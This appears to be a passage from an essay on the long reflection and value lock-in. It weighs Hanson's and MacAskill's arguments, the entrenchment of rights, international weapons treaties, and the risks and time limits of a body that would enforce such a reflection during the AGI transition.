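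Hanson (2021) gives reasons to take that possibility seriously in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*. Within a few decades, many small choices add up to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Preventing all such changes for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than one that only had to prevent nuclear war or pandemics. People would also grow used to a static society and might come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

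Others doubt that the stages can happen in Ord's order. The encyclopedia entry *Long reflection* notes that becoming safe may require irreversible decisions about global government, space and human enhancement that the reflection was supposed to settle. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that restricting physical progress could weaken people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress. *The Long (Self-)Correction* raises the separate concern that people are too bad at philosophy and long-term strategy to be ready for powerful technologies, and that correcting these flaws would take a long time and might fail.

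These objections are strong against halting nearly all change for thousands of years, but much weaker against delaying a few exceptional decisions, such as who may claim other star systems. Hanson himself accepts that it might be possible to slow change in a few areas for a limited time.

### The lock-in paradox

Even a short delay needs somebody to enforce it. MacAskill calls the general problem the "lock-in paradox", because people must lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. If a society leaves everything open, a group can use that openness to take away everyone else's freedom.

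The best case for entrenching basic rights is that a majority may otherwise destroy the means of correcting its own mistakes. For example, a government with majority support could jail the critics who point out its mistakes or cancel the elections that could remove it. The legal scholar John Hart Ely argued in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980) that American judges should mainly protect fair political participation and leave most other moral questions to voters.

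Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, objects in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that citizens also disagree about what rights people have. Entrenching one view lets judges make the final decision on questions that voters could settle. This seems a good reason to entrench few rights and describe them broadly. The objection is weaker when a majority wants to stop its opponents from voting, because those opponents couldn't use the next election to undo the decision.

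A useful test is whether people who dislike a rule can still argue against it, organise and eventually change it. Free speech and regular elections pass this test, but a permanent ban on criticising the national religion fails, even if the religion is true. The ban on slavery removes an option, but it protects later choice because enslaved people had almost no say in the laws they lived under. The Corwin Amendment would have kept them excluded from lawmaking and protected the slaveholders' opinion.

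The test is less helpful when people disagree about who should have a say. If every digital mind gets a vote, copies could soon outnumber humans and control every election, but if none does, most of the thinking beings who ever live may have no political power. Either rule could permanently shut out billions, which supports MacAskill's preference for temporary rules on this question.

The case for entrenchment is also strong for bans on weapons that could kill everyone. Later generations could repeal a mistaken ban, but they couldn't reverse extinction. Suppose a weapon creates a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year. Humanity would then have a 37% chance of surviving for a thousand years. If a ban cut the annual risk to 0.01%, the chance of surviving that long would be 90%.

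Countries can leave or break existing weapons bans. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no end date, but members can leave with three months' notice. It also lacks inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after joining. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has inspectors, and by July 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. Even so, Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013.

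Some bans protect later choice but also preserve an old distribution of power. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 initially had a term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. The treaty has probably reduced the number of countries with nuclear weapons, but it recognises only the five countries that had tested one before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. People in other countries can reasonably support the restriction and still object to that privilege.

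Keeping choices open requires more than preventing extinction. In *Beyond existential risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) criticise Nick Bostrom's "Maxipok", the principle that reducing existential risk should be the overwhelming priority for anyone trying to improve the long-term future. They argue that it treats most futures as either nearly worthless or nearly ideal, and that people can also influence which values and institutions become locked in.

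### Who guards the reflection?

Hanson's main objection is that a power strong enough to protect reflection may be the most likely source of lock-in. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he discusses MacAskill's suggestion of international norms to stop any country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops a company from dominating a market. Hanson guesses that values would converge much faster if a central body regulated the competition between them. He suspects that many supporters of regulation think they already know the best values and fear those values would lose. He also doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much in the past.

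MacAskill's own work supports part of this objection. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that a world government's constitution could last an extremely long time.

One reply is that leaving competition alone is also dangerous. MacAskill argues that the ideologies with the greatest military power would try to eliminate their rivals, so a world without central rules could end in the same kind of dominance. *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* argues instead that Hanson dislikes the long reflection mainly because he doesn't share the goal of making the future good by present human values. This may explain why he worries less about value change, but it doesn't answer his claim that the enforcers could become permanent.

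Ord tries to reduce that danger by giving the enforcers a narrow mandate. He doesn't want a single world state, and guesses that the safest option is the "bare minimum" of binding international rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. Inspectors who may visit only certain laboratories have less power to abuse than a government that can veto any social change. However, a narrow mandate can grow, and it can have wide effects even if it doesn't. Britain's competition regulator, for example, complicated Google's plan to replace third-party cookies.

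Another way to reduce the danger is to limit how long the enforcers hold power. Suppose the first decade of AGI carries a 20% chance that one group takes permanent control. A central body could prevent this, but has a 0.5% chance each year of becoming a permanent tyranny itself. That risk adds up to about 5% over ten years, so the body is worth having for that long, but it grows to more than 99% over a thousand years.

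The body would therefore have to give up its power when the dangerous decade ended. Intelsat's temporary terms suited the United States partly because they attracted partners. A world authority with loyal AI soldiers would need no partners, so other countries could enforce an expiry date only if they had kept enough power of their own.
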